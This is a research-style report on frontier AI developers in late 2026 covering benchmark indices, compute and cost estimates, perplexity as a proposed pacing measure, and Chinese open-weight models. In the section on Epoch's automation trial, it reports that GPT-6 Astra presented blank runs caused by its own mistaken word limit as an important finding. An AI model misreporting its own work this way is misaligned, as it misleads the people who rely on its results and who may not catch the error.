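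An index also has the faults of its benchmarks. Ho and colleagues warn that developers can optimise a model for particular tests without improving it across the board. Artificial Analysis (2026) tried to limit this in September by giving more weight to questions it keeps private. It also dropped GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, because the best models were already scoring near the maximum. Such changes keep an index useful but make old scores hard to compare with new ones. GPT-6 Astra's score on the Intelligence Index rose from 53 at the end of September to about 57 in mid-November, presumably because the tests had changed.

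### Which developers are within a year of the best

Published lists of frontier developers vary in length. Sexton's list of May 2026 had seven models, each from a different developer: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Elon Musk's xAI, the French company Mistral and the Chinese company DeepSeek. In August, the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* gave OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind "a clear lead". It also described Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, DeepSeek and Moonshot as developing frontier models, though it used the "match or exceed" definition, which the released models of a company clearly behind the leaders cannot meet.

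Google was also counted among the three partly because of its reputation. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) announced on 30 September that Google was "back" among the top three laboratories, which implies that it had dropped out by Artificial Analysis' measure. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Google's previous model above its cheaper Flash class, scored only 30, against 53 for Argon.

The one-year margin that Brundage and colleagues proposed gives a clearer answer. The best model on the ECI in early December 2025 was Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which Epoch AI puts at 154, so a model that scores at least 154 counts as a frontier model.

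Many models pass the test because the record has risen by 20 points since then. Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra, Opus 5.5 and Argon pass easily. So does Gemini 3.8 Flash, a cheaper Google model from September, with 157. Opus 4.7 still passes with 156, and Claude Opus 4.6, from February, barely passes. OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, fails with a score of 150 from Epoch AI. However, the range for that score reaches 156, so the index can't show for certain whether a model near the cut-off passes.

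Meta and xAI very probably qualify. Meta's cheap model Muse Ember, new in November, scored 36 on the Intelligence Index, six points more than Gemini 3.1 Pro had in September. Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded Gemini 3 Pro in February 2026, so its score is a reasonable estimate of what the best models could do a year ago, allowing for changes to the index. On AA-Briefcase, a test of long office projects that uses chess-style ratings, Meta's stronger model, Muse Wonder, scored 1659 and xAI's Grok 4.7 scored 1638 in late October. Both were ahead of Gemini 4 Carbon, at 1609, but behind the Chinese developer Moonshot, at 1678.

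| Developer | Newest leading model | Date | Within a year of the best? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | 9 November 2026 | yes |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | 17 November 2026 | yes |
| Google | Gemini 4 Neon | 18 November 2026 | yes |
| Meta | Muse Wonder 1.0 | by 28 October 2026 | very probably |
| xAI | Grok 4.7 | by 28 October 2026 | very probably |
| Microsoft | MAI Code 2 | by 19 November 2026 | uncertain |
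| Nvidia | Nemotron family | several releases | uncertain |
| Mistral | Mistral Large 3 | December 2025 | probably not |

The evidence for the last three rows is thin. The blog that published *Gemini 4 Neon Review* (Aleinikov, 2026) lists Microsoft's MAI Code 2 among its reviews, but the name suggests a programming model, which might not count as general-purpose. The Center for American Progress mentions Nvidia without naming a model. Mistral Large 3 is about a year old, so it would qualify only if it matched Gemini 3 Pro, the leading model at the time of its release. A newer Mistral model could qualify instead.

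### Different tasks, different leaders

Even between the top two, the order depends on the task. Artificial Analysis found GPT-6.2 Astra ahead of Fable 5.2 at building interactive 3D scenes, by 1318 to 1271, and at planning and acting in robotics tasks, by 79 to 75. Fable 5.2 did better on factual knowledge and a set of hard physics problems. On an index of coding agents, Neon scored 59 to Fable 5.2's 58 and cost less than half as much per task.

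GDPx, a benchmark from the research firm SemiAnalysis, reverses the order of the general indices. It has 206 tasks in eleven fields that its makers consider especially valuable, including chip design, law and materials science. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) report in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* scores of 19.3 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra, 16.4 percent for Fable 5.2 and 10.9 percent for Gemini 4 Carbon. Carbon narrowly beat the newer Neon. They conclude that Google is still well behind the other two companies, whereas the Intelligence Index places Neon almost level with GPT-6.2 Astra.

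Part of the difference comes from safeguards. Kan and colleagues explain that filters on the OpenAI and Anthropic models block some tasks in cybersecurity, biology and alignment research, and a blocked task earns no marks. Neon had the best result in biology, probably because its rivals refused more often. Counting a refusal as a failure makes sense for a biologist who needs an answer, but the resulting score is too low for a regulator who wants to know what the underlying model could do.

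In more ordinary jobs, the expensive models do not always score highest. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* includes a test of tax work in which an attempt passes only if it satisfies 95 percent of the marking scheme. Claude Sonnet 5.5 led by passing 10.8 percent of attempts, ahead of Fable 5.1 with 9.6 percent. Muse Wonder (6 percent) and Grok 4.7 (5 percent) both beat GPT-6 Astra (4.8 percent), the predecessor of OpenAI's current top model.

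Developers also publish their own comparisons, which need more caution. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* contains a results table in which Fable 5.2 leads most rows. By Anthropic's figures, it scored 74.6 percent on Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific research by agents, against 68.1 for GPT-6 Astra. But the table omits GPT-6.2 Astra, and when Artificial Analysis ran this benchmark with the newer model, OpenAI was ahead. Anthropic did include a test that Fable 5.2 lost, AutomationBench, which covers business workflows. Gemini 4 Carbon scored 53.9 percent on it and Fable 5.2 scored 51.4. In its launch figures, OpenAI emphasised a gain of 5.2 points over its own earlier model on a test of professional tasks, according to Rojas. Such results can be accurate and still be a poor basis for a ranking, because the developer chooses the tests, the settings and the rival models.

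### Epoch's attempt to automate its own work

Most benchmarks use tasks that a computer can mark. Epoch AI wanted to know how models would do on its own staff's work, much of which has to be assessed by judgement. In October it gave six models 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, data centre research and experiment design. Each model received about as much background information as a new employee would, along with its own workspace and Google account, and had one attempt at each task without human help.

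Epoch's staff marked the output by hand against a list of qualities they would expect from a colleague. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) explain that a score of 100 percent would mean Epoch could safely hand over the task. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65 percent, which the researchers call "still a failed task". An employee who submitted such work would have had to revise it.

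GPT-6 Astra designed a pilot experiment on other models but set their word limit too low, so 22 percent of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these blanks as an important finding about the models' abilities. Fable 5.1 was given many examples of Epoch's graphic style but drew a chart too crowded to get its point across, while a human designer made a simple one. Someone who read only the finished report might not notice Astra's mistake, and finding it could take an expert much of the time the model had saved.

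Epoch repeated the exercise in November with six models, including the two new leaders. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent, no better than its predecessor in October. Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent, although the two models roughly tie on the ECI. In research tasks the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the key findings, and they preferred their own output to better human work.

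The 17-point gap is good evidence that a composite index can hide a large practical difference. It is weaker evidence about jobs in general, because there are few tasks, all from one small research organisation. No model met the standard on any task, partly because Epoch had already removed a basic chart-making task that Fable 5.1 could usually do acceptably in one try. Epoch now partly automates that work. If it keeps removing tasks that models master, models will continue to fail all the tasks that remain.

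### Perplexity as a common yardstick

OpenAI has proposed a different measure that needs no exam questions. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argues that developers should compare their models by perplexity, a standard measure of how well a model predicts text. (The term is unrelated to the search company Perplexity.) He reasons that most other techniques merely harness an intelligence that comes from pre-training, so developers should track progress in prediction.

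To measure perplexity, a researcher takes a text that the model has not seen and records the probability, p, that the model gave to each token that actually came next. The average of −ln p over the whole text is called the loss, and

perplexity = e^loss

A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a perplexity of 2, the same uncertainty as a coin toss. Lower perplexity is better. OpenAI measures its models' loss on internal code that it keeps out of training. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) gives the loss as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, and about 0.76 when models began to solve open mathematical problems. If these losses use natural logarithms, perplexity fell from 2.7 to 2.1, and the typical probability of the right token rose from 37 to 47 percent.

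Pachocki wants developers to adopt common limits based partly on this number. They would not train past a limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour to an agreed standard. On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, took up the idea in a joint essay. They credited Pachocki with the measure and proposed that laboratories agree on how far AI may exceed human ability, with new safeguards required at each stage.

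A perplexity limit would catch much of the progress that the training compute thresholds in existing laws miss, because better algorithms and data lower perplexity even when the number of training operations stays the same. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a comment making this point from a staff member at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models.

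But the number leaves out everything that happens after pre-training. Mowshowitz observes that OpenAI's graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, though the later model was far more capable. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, made the same objection on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss curve in return for OpenAI's and called loss an excellent research tool but a flawed basis for a limit. His figures show that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had the same loss, near 0.904, but scored 127 and 142.5 on a capability index that Anthropic uses. The difference came from later training, in which o1 learned to reason at length before answering.

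Kaplan also thinks developers could easily game the measure. If a limit covered only pre-training, they would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he warns "may be a more dangerous path". A limit meant to buy time for safety research could then do more to change how companies build powerful models than to delay those models.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov tried to estimate how much progress would continue under a cap. Among downloadable reasoning models with the same perplexity, ECI scores rose 52 percent as fast (range 35 to 75 percent) as the record for all downloadable reasoning models. If this held for the leading companies, a cap would at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov doubts that the result would apply exactly to them, and the slowdown could well be smaller, since companies would move their best researchers to work the cap didn't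 restrict.

Losses are also hard to compare between companies. Each laboratory measures loss on its own code, and models divide text into tokens differently, so 0.76 at OpenAI and 0.76 at Anthropic do not represent the same performance. Measuring loss per character on a common text would remove much of this mismatch, but someone would have to keep the text secret from every developer and run the test. According to The Rupture Brief, neither OpenAI essay provides for outside checks, while Kaplan suggests placing independent evaluators inside the laboratories.

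## What it took to train GPT-6 Astra, and why few companies can do the same

OpenAI disclosed a few facts about how it trained GPT-6 Astra, which it launched on 3 September 2026 and has since followed with GPT-6.2 Astra. Aidan Clark, a vice president of research, told reporters that the model had involved OpenAI's largest training run "by far". Forlini reported in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet* (2026) that it was the first time the company had pre-trained a model on more than 100,000 GPUs at its Stargate site in Texas. GPUs, or graphics processing units, are the chips that do most of the arithmetic in AI training, and Stargate is OpenAI's data centre programme.

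The chips were Nvidia's Grace Blackwell type, according to a post by Nvidia's chief executive quoted in PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest*. OpenAI also said that other models played a significant role in supervising the training, a first for the company, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*. They could have graded the new model's answers, watched for technical faults, or both. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, declined to discuss the model's architecture in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, and OpenAI published no total for its training compute.

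### Estimating the training compute

Outsiders can make a rough estimate from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips, their peak speed, their utilisation (the share of that speed they achieve) and the seconds they ran. Utilisation is well below 100 percent because chips spend time waiting for data from memory and from each other. Suppose that 100,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations per second, ran at 40 percent utilisation for 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds:

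10⁵ × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × (7.8 × 10⁶) ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP

Only the number of chips comes from OpenAI. A speed of 10¹⁵ operations per second is about right for Nvidia's older H100, but a Grace Blackwell GPU can do roughly 2.5 × 10¹⁵ on 16-bit numbers, a common format for training, and about twice that on less precise 8-bit numbers. The table shows the result for each speed and three possible durations, still at 40 percent utilisation.

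| Peak speed of each chip | 30 days | 90 days | 180 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁵ per second (H100) | 1.0 × 10²⁶ | 3.1 × 10²⁶ | 6.2 × 10²⁶ |
| 2.5 × 10¹⁵ (Grace Blackwell, 16-bit) | 2.6 × 10²⁶ | 7.8 × 10²⁶ | 1.6 × 10²⁷ |
| 5 × 10¹⁵ (Grace Blackwell, 8-bit) | 5.2 × 10²⁶ | 1.6 × 10²⁷ | 3.1 × 10²⁷ |

The highest figure is 30 times the lowest, so the estimate is useful only for broad comparisons. Every figure would halve at 20 percent utilisation. The total would also be lower if OpenAI used all 100,000 chips for only part of the run, and higher once it added reinforcement learning. Even a 30-day run on Grace Blackwell chips at 20 percent utilisation would take 1.3 × 10²⁶ operations, which is above California's legal threshold.

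### What one run costs, and what a year of research costs

Running 100,000 chips for the assumed 90 days would take 100,000 × 90 × 24 = 216 million chip-hours. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026), a study for Epoch AI, assumed a price of $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour for the H800, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market. At those prices, the run would cost between $320 million and $650 million. Grace Blackwell chips are more expensive, so a 90-day run probably cost more.

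This is consistent with longer-term estimates. In *The price of the frontier*, Poleg charts Epoch AI's figures up to July 2026 and finds that the most expensive training run to date cost hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times as much as GPT-4's in 2023. Each run's cost includes only a share of the hardware's price, based on how much of the hardware's useful life the run took up.

OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). The illustrative run would cost a few hundred million dollars, about 1 percent of the 2026 commitment. In 2025, about half of OpenAI's computing power went to serving users and half to research and development.

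Final training runs also account for less than half of research spending. Denain and Wu studied OpenAI and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, which disclosed their research spending when they went public in Hong Kong in January 2026. For each company, Denain and Wu compared research spending with the estimated cost of training the models it released about three months later.

| Company and period | Research compute | Share for final runs | Cost of final runs |
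|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | about $480 million |
| MiniMax, October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | about $32 million |
| Z.ai, July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | about $27 million |

The rest paid for experiments at various scales, artificial training data, and models the companies never released. The exact shares are uncertain. MiniMax's share depends heavily on a guess about one video model, and falls to about 12 percent without that model family. Chips sit idle more often during experiments, so final runs probably account for a larger share of the computing operations than of the spending. But a company that budgeted only for the final run would run badly short of money unless it already knew which methods worked.

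### Chips and power

Epoch AI's central estimates of computing power at the end of 2025 are the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s for OpenAI, 1.58 million for Google DeepMind, 1.19 million for Anthropic, 1 million for Meta's AI laboratory and 615,000 for SpaceXAI, formerly xAI. About 250,000 H100s would match the speed of 100,000 Grace Blackwell GPUs. That is a seventh of OpenAI's total and two-fifths of SpaceXAI's. All five developers therefore had enough computing power for a run of this size, if they could connect enough of it and spare it from other work.

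Few others could do so. Epoch AI estimates that these five together probably used less than half of the world's AI computing power, but many companies share the rest, and most of it already has other uses. Bogaart and colleagues report a rough estimate that the capacity to serve AI models grows three- to fourfold a year while demand grows about tenfold. Even OpenAI was "so compute bottlenecked" that it had cancelled products, including its video generator Sora, Brockman told Stratechery.

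The chips also need a building and a power supply. OpenAI's computing capacity drew 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. At the same power per unit of computing, 100,000 Grace Blackwell GPUs would draw about 0.27 gigawatts, roughly as much as 200,000 American homes, though newer chips are more efficient and might need less. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the up-front cost of a one-gigawatt data centre at $38 billion, which implies about $10 billion for a 0.27-gigawatt site. Using such a site for three months costs far less than building it, but someone has to build it first, and the owner will want a tenant for years.

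### Capital

OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of their hardware and mostly rent it, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. OpenAI reportedly rents on long-term contracts. A company that rents avoids construction costs but has to convince the owner that it can pay for years. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), a commentary on the company's filing to sell shares to the public, reports that Anthropic has promised roughly $800 billion for future compute and had $131 billion on hand.

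Revenue makes such promises believable. Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 and spent $8.9 billion on compute and infrastructure, according to EconoTimes's *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). You and Bye's *An update on AI's most important number* (2026) put OpenAI's revenue at a rate of more than $40 billion a year by late August. Epoch AI concluded in a case study of Anthropic that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to more computing power at the frontier. That conclusion doesn't extend to a start-up without customers, which would have to persuade investors to pay for years of research before it had anything to sell.

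The largest sums come from the companies that own the data centres, the biggest of which include Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta. In April, Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) put the group's expected capital spending on AI for the year at nearly $700 billion. That would pay for more than a thousand training runs at the prices estimated above, but much of the new capacity will serve cloud customers and existing products, and some of the money goes to data centre leases, power contracts and the upkeep of existing systems.

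### People, methods and data

Brockman called a run on this many GPUs "a real engineering challenge". When a chip fails, the engineers may have to restart the run from the last saved copy of the model, and with 100,000 chips there are many chances for one to fail. Skilled staff can therefore save a lot of money. At 20 percent utilisation instead of 40, the 3.1 × 10²⁶ operations in the first calculation would take 180 days instead of 90, adding between $320 million and $650 million to the bill.

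Engineers and researchers with this experience are scarce, and the leading companies can pay them well. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic earns about $14 million of revenue per employee and OpenAI about $6.5 million, both more than any technology company among the world's 2,000 largest public companies. The staff also know what their employer tried and abandoned. Launch announcements leave out most of this knowledge, so a rival has to pay for the same failed experiments or hire someone who saw them.

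Data is harder to assess because developers disclose so little about it. A common rule of thumb is to use about 20 training tokens per parameter. Combined with the formula C = 6ND, it implies that 3.1 × 10²⁶ operations would suit a model with 1.6 trillion parameters and 32 trillion tokens of text, though OpenAI may have chosen quite different numbers. Any company can collect text from the public web, but material for later training, such as difficult tasks with answers that a computer can check, is scarcer. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, mentions "targeted training for professional environments", which a competitor cannot reproduce from a web archive. A developer with spare chips can have its existing models write some of the missing material, so more compute can ease a shortage of data.

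### Is money the whole explanation?

Cost alone does not keep the group small, because Meta has the money and chips but still trails the leading developers. Its laboratory had a central estimate of 1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, compared with 1.19 million for Anthropic, and the uncertainty ranges overlap so much that Meta may have had more. Its parent company can also pay for research out of advertising profits. Yet Anthropic leads the Intelligence Index, and Meta has no model in the top three. The comparison is imperfect because it uses last year's chips to explain this year's models, but it is hard to attribute Meta's position to a lack of funds.

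SpaceXAI's record supports the same conclusion. Under its earlier name, xAI, it trained Grok-3, the largest run on Epoch AI's list of disclosed models, but did not gain a lasting lead. SpaceX now rents computing capacity to Anthropic and Google. Anthropic's contract could be worth tens of billions of dollars, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). A company held back only by a shortage of compute would presumably keep its chips, though renting them out may simply be good business.

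Cheaper models can also come close. In October 2026, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 scored highest among open-weight models on Epoch AI's index of cyber ability, matching the best closed models of six or seven months earlier, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Z.ai spent $216 million on research compute in the year to June 2025, about 4 percent of what OpenAI spent on it in 2024. Z.ai's budget had probably grown by the time it trained GLM-5.3, and the index covers only cyber ability, but the spending gap is still far larger than a lag of six or seven months would suggest.

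One explanation, from Denain and Wu, is that a follower can skip many experiments because the leaders have already shown what works. It can read their papers, hire their staff, study their models' behaviour or train on their models' outputs. If so, followers should spend a larger share of their research compute on final runs than leaders do. MiniMax fits this prediction but Z.ai does not, and three companies are too few to show whether the explanation is right.

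Model size isn't decisive either. OpenAI described GPT-6 Astra to Forlini as "a very large model", but in OpenAI's own launch table, Google's cheaper Gemini 3.8 Flash came close to it on the Intelligence Index, 58.7 to 61.2. On DeepSWE, a programming test, the scores were 73.8 and 74.1 percent. Astra did much better on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests work at a computer's command line, scoring 57.9 percent against 19.1. Google has nearly as much compute as OpenAI and may have used a larger model to train Flash, so these scores are little evidence that a company with little money could have made it.

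A developer therefore needs a lot of money to reach the frontier first, but money does not guarantee that it will get there. A developer with much less can follow some months behind, at least while the leaders' methods keep spreading.

### Signs that the group is growing or shrinking

The cost of a single training run is becoming a less useful guide to how hard it is to compete. Poleg's estimate of a tenfold increase since GPT-4 is about a doubling each year, slightly below the 2.4-fold yearly growth that Epoch AI found in a 2024 study of 45 frontier models. Total spending on compute is growing faster, about threefold a year at OpenAI and fourfold at Anthropic. Some of the largest recent runs may be missing from the data because developers disclose less than they used to. But if the figures are roughly right, a newcomer would have more trouble matching the leaders' yearly research budgets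 than paying for one run.

The world's supply of new AI computing power grows about 2.5-fold a year, more slowly than either company's spending. If this continues, the leaders will take a growing share of the supply. The group of companies able to train frontier models would probably shrink if the five largest developers came to use well over half of the world's AI compute and the others fell further behind on the same tests. A model from outside the five that was no more than a year behind the best would be a sign that the group was growing, especially if its developer had a modest research budget and didn't copy a leader's outputs.

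OpenAI's next large training run should provide better evidence of how much scale limits competition. Huang mentioned plans to bring 400,000 GPUs online, about four times as many as GPT-6 Astra used. If developers with a quarter of that hardware still match the resulting model within a few months, scale is a weak barrier. If they take much longer than they did to match GPT-6 Astra, scale has become a stronger barrier than it was.

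## DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba: strong models anyone can download

Several of the developers some months behind the leaders are Chinese companies that publish their models' weights. The strongest open-weight model in early December 2026 is Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI. On one general index, it scores the same as a model Anthropic released about two months before Moonshot published the weights. Anyone can download it without asking permission, but few people own computers that can run it.

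### The strongest open models

DeepSeek released V4 in April 2026 and has since replaced the largest version with a smaller model. Reuters' *DeepSeek Releases Official V4 Pro Model as it Steps Up Expansion* (2026) reported the official release of V4-Pro on 13 August. Four weeks later, DeepSeek (2026) introduced V4.1-Flash and said it would send all V4-Pro requests to the new model until a V4.1-Pro was ready. V4.1-Flash has 552 billion parameters, about a third as many as V4-Pro. DeepSeek cited tests in which the smaller model did better on performance, cost and speed, but a review on the Korean forum PyTorchKR, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), points out that the company did not publish the data. DeepSeek updated V4.1-Flash on 17 October, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek releases V4.1 Flash-1017 with stronger coding and agent capabilities* (2026).

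Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 on 27 July. K3.1 Pro is the same model with much more training after pre-training. Moonshot put it online on 23 October and released its weights on 4 November.

Unlike Alibaba's earlier flagships, its best model, the 2.4-trillion-parameter Qwen4-Max, is closed (Stan, *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*, 16 November 2026). Alibaba still publishes smaller models, including Qwen4-35B-A3B (TechNode, *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context*, 4 December 2026).

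| Model | Developer | Weights published | Parameters | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | 4 November 2026 | 2.8 trillion | Moonshot's own, for the original K3 |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | DeepSeek | 10 September 2026 | 552 billion | MIT |
| Qwen4-35B-A3B | Alibaba | by 4 December 2026 | 35 billion | Apache 2.0 |

The MIT and Apache licences let people modify a model and sell products that use it. Moonshot's statement *Kimi K3开放日* allows anyone to use K3 internally or build it into a product for end users, and refers readers to the licence for other uses.

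The leading American open-weight model is Amazon's Ergo, whose weights came out on 1 December. It trails K3.1 Pro by about three months, according to *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026).

### How many months behind

Raschka calculates an open model's lag by finding the day when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score and counting the days since. K3.1 Pro scores 337 on Artificial Analysis' Progress Index, which compares models over time on a common scale. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level on 1 September, so the lag was 64 days when Moonshot released K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November, and 93 days on 3 December. The lag grows by a day every day until someone publishes a better open model. On 3 December the best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

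Raschka puts the gap at release at 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, 130 days for DeepSeek-R1 in 2025, and 95 days for Kimi K3. Open models have narrowed the gap since R1, but it is about as wide as it was in mid-2024.

The online AI platform Hugging Face gives a similar estimate in its autumn report, according to 凤凰网科技's *Hugging Face最新报告* (2026). Using a composite ranking called AI World, it estimates that leading open models are two to five months behind closed ones with similar scores. The lag may be longer in some fields. On Epoch AI's index of cyber ability, the best open-weight model in October, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, was six or seven months behind.

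Results also depend on the index. In *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Willison (2026) noted that Artificial Analysis gave the model 55 points on its Intelligence Index in October. Only Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher, while Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both scored 53. Kimi therefore beat the model it only ties with on the Progress Index, which Artificial Analysis also produces.

Benchmark scores also depend on who runs the test. Moonshot reports on its Kimi blog that K3.1 Pro scored 65.7 percent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, just behind Opus 5.5 at 66.4. In Alibaba's charts, which Stan describes, Kimi K3.1 scored 67.2 on the same benchmark and Opus 5.5 scored 59.6. A difference of that size could easily come from the software and time limits each company gave the models.

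A benchmark lag can understate the practical gap. The leading companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, as Raschka acknowledges, and a developer may have trained its model to do well on popular tests. Alibaba's Qwen4-Max beat Opus 5.5 by 75.7 to 74.2 on one programming test, DeepSWE, but lost to it by 11 points on Terminal-Bench, so a customer who saw only the DeepSWE result would expect the two models to be about equally good at programming.

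The lag can also make open models seem less useful than they are, because many jobs do not need the best model. In the Hugging Face report, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 beat Claude Fable 5 at designing web pages from a single request, with a list price of $4.40 per million output tokens compared with $50. A business that makes web pages would gain little from the more expensive model's lead at other tasks. The business could also train the open model further on its own examples, which might matter more than three months of general progress.

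### What a user gets from a download

Someone who downloads a model needs no account or approval from the developer, and can keep using it after the developer retires it. DeepSeek retired V4-Pro from its own service within weeks of the official release, but a developer cannot retire copies of an open model on other people's machines. Users can also keep private data on their own computers. However, the downloaded weights do not include the developer's filters and monitoring, which run on its service.

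The main obstacle is memory. A computer normally has to hold all of a model's parameters in fast memory, so the minimum is:

memory in bytes = number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters, since further training changes their values but not their number. At 16 bits each, they take up:

2.8 × 10¹² × 16 ÷ 8 = 5.6 × 10¹² bytes, or 5.6 terabytes

Storing each parameter in 4 bits reduces this to 1.4 terabytes, usually with some loss of quality. An Nvidia H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the compressed model needs at least 18 of them, plus memory for the text it is processing. H100s usually come in servers of eight, so a realistic minimum is three servers, or 24 chips in total. At the $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour that Denain and Wu assumed for a similar chip, renting them for 30 days would cost between $26,000 and $52,000.

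K3 is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only 16 of its 896 experts for each token. This saves computation but not memory, because the next token may need different experts.

| Model | Memory at 16 bits | At 8 bits | At 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 5.6 terabytes | 2.8 terabytes | 1.4 terabytes |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 1.1 terabytes | 552 gigabytes | 276 gigabytes |
| Qwen4-35B-A3B | 70 gigabytes | 35 gigabytes | 17.5 gigabytes |

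V4.1-Flash fits on a single eight-chip server at 8 bits. The small Qwen model needs slightly more memory than the table shows because of extra components. At 4 bits, it can still run on a well-equipped laptop. Most people who run an open model at home are therefore using one far weaker than K3.1 Pro.

Everyone else can pay a hosting company. The host can refuse customers, raise prices or read their requests, but customers can move to another host that offers the same model. An employer may also forbid a model that anyone can download. In October the US Department of Homeland Security issued an order restricting DeepSeek and its models in federal civilian procurement, according to *Latest open artifacts (#25)* (Brand and Lambert, 2026). Brand and Lambert add that it was unclear how the order would treat models that others had fine-tuned from DeepSeek's.

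China may add its own controls. Brand and Lambert describe a proposal by its commerce ministry to require government approval before companies share frontier models and some other technologies abroad. Open-source technologies would get automatic approval, so the immediate effect on downloads might be small. But the government would then have a procedure it could tighten later.

### The dispute over distillation

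On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies of "industrial-scale" distillation, or training their own models on the outputs of American ones. The six include DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...* (2026).

Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...* (2026) cites an unnamed US official who said that Washington sees distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. In talks in July, Chinese officials reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique.

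Training one model on another's outputs is common, as the officials say, and is not illegal in itself. Brand and Lambert cite Nvidia's Nemotron models, which were trained on DeepSeek's outputs. But DeepSeek publishes its recent models under a licence that permits almost any use, whereas OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict the use of their models to build competitors. A company may therefore lack permission to use the technique on a particular model, even though the technique is standard.

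How much distillation contributed is harder to establish. Moonshot attributes part of K3's performance to changes in the model's design and training software, which it says yield 2.5 times as much capability from the same amount of computation. A company cannot obtain such improvements just by collecting a rival's answers. Moonshot also published a technical report and some of the software, so other engineers can check the improvements. This supports the view that distillation is one factor among several, but it may still have been a major one, because a well-designed model can also learn a great deal from a rival's outputs.

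The timing fits either account. Moonshot launched K3.1 Pro 52 days after Fable 5.1 appeared, which left little time to train on that model's answers, but Moonshot could have used older models' answers. American companies know how much suspicious traffic they received and the Chinese developers know what they trained on, but neither side has published enough to separate the causes. If the lag grew whenever American companies restricted access to their best models, that would be good evidence that distillation had been keeping it short.

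### Limits on chips

The US also restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China. When Moonshot released K3, it said its computing power was limited, and it reported the speed of one component on Nvidia's H20, a weaker chip made for the Chinese market. But in July the White House accused the company of using banned Nvidia chips (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). If the accusation is correct, K3 is poor evidence that a developer can come close to the frontier while obeying the export rules.

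A shortage of chips also limits how many customers a developer can serve. Three days after unveiling K3, Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers because demand had exceeded its computing capacity. Krywko (2026) argues in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that open weights are a practical answer, since other organisations can run the model on their own hardware. K3 can then reach many more users than Moonshot's own chips could serve, though those organisations' customers may pay Moonshot nothing.

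Another response is to make models cheaper to run. V4.1-Flash activates only 8 billion of its 552 billion parameters to read each token and 16 billion to write one. It also needs a quarter as much fast memory as its predecessor to keep track of a long text. Any company would want these savings, so the export limits may not be the reason for them, but they matter more to a company that cannot buy all the chips it wants.

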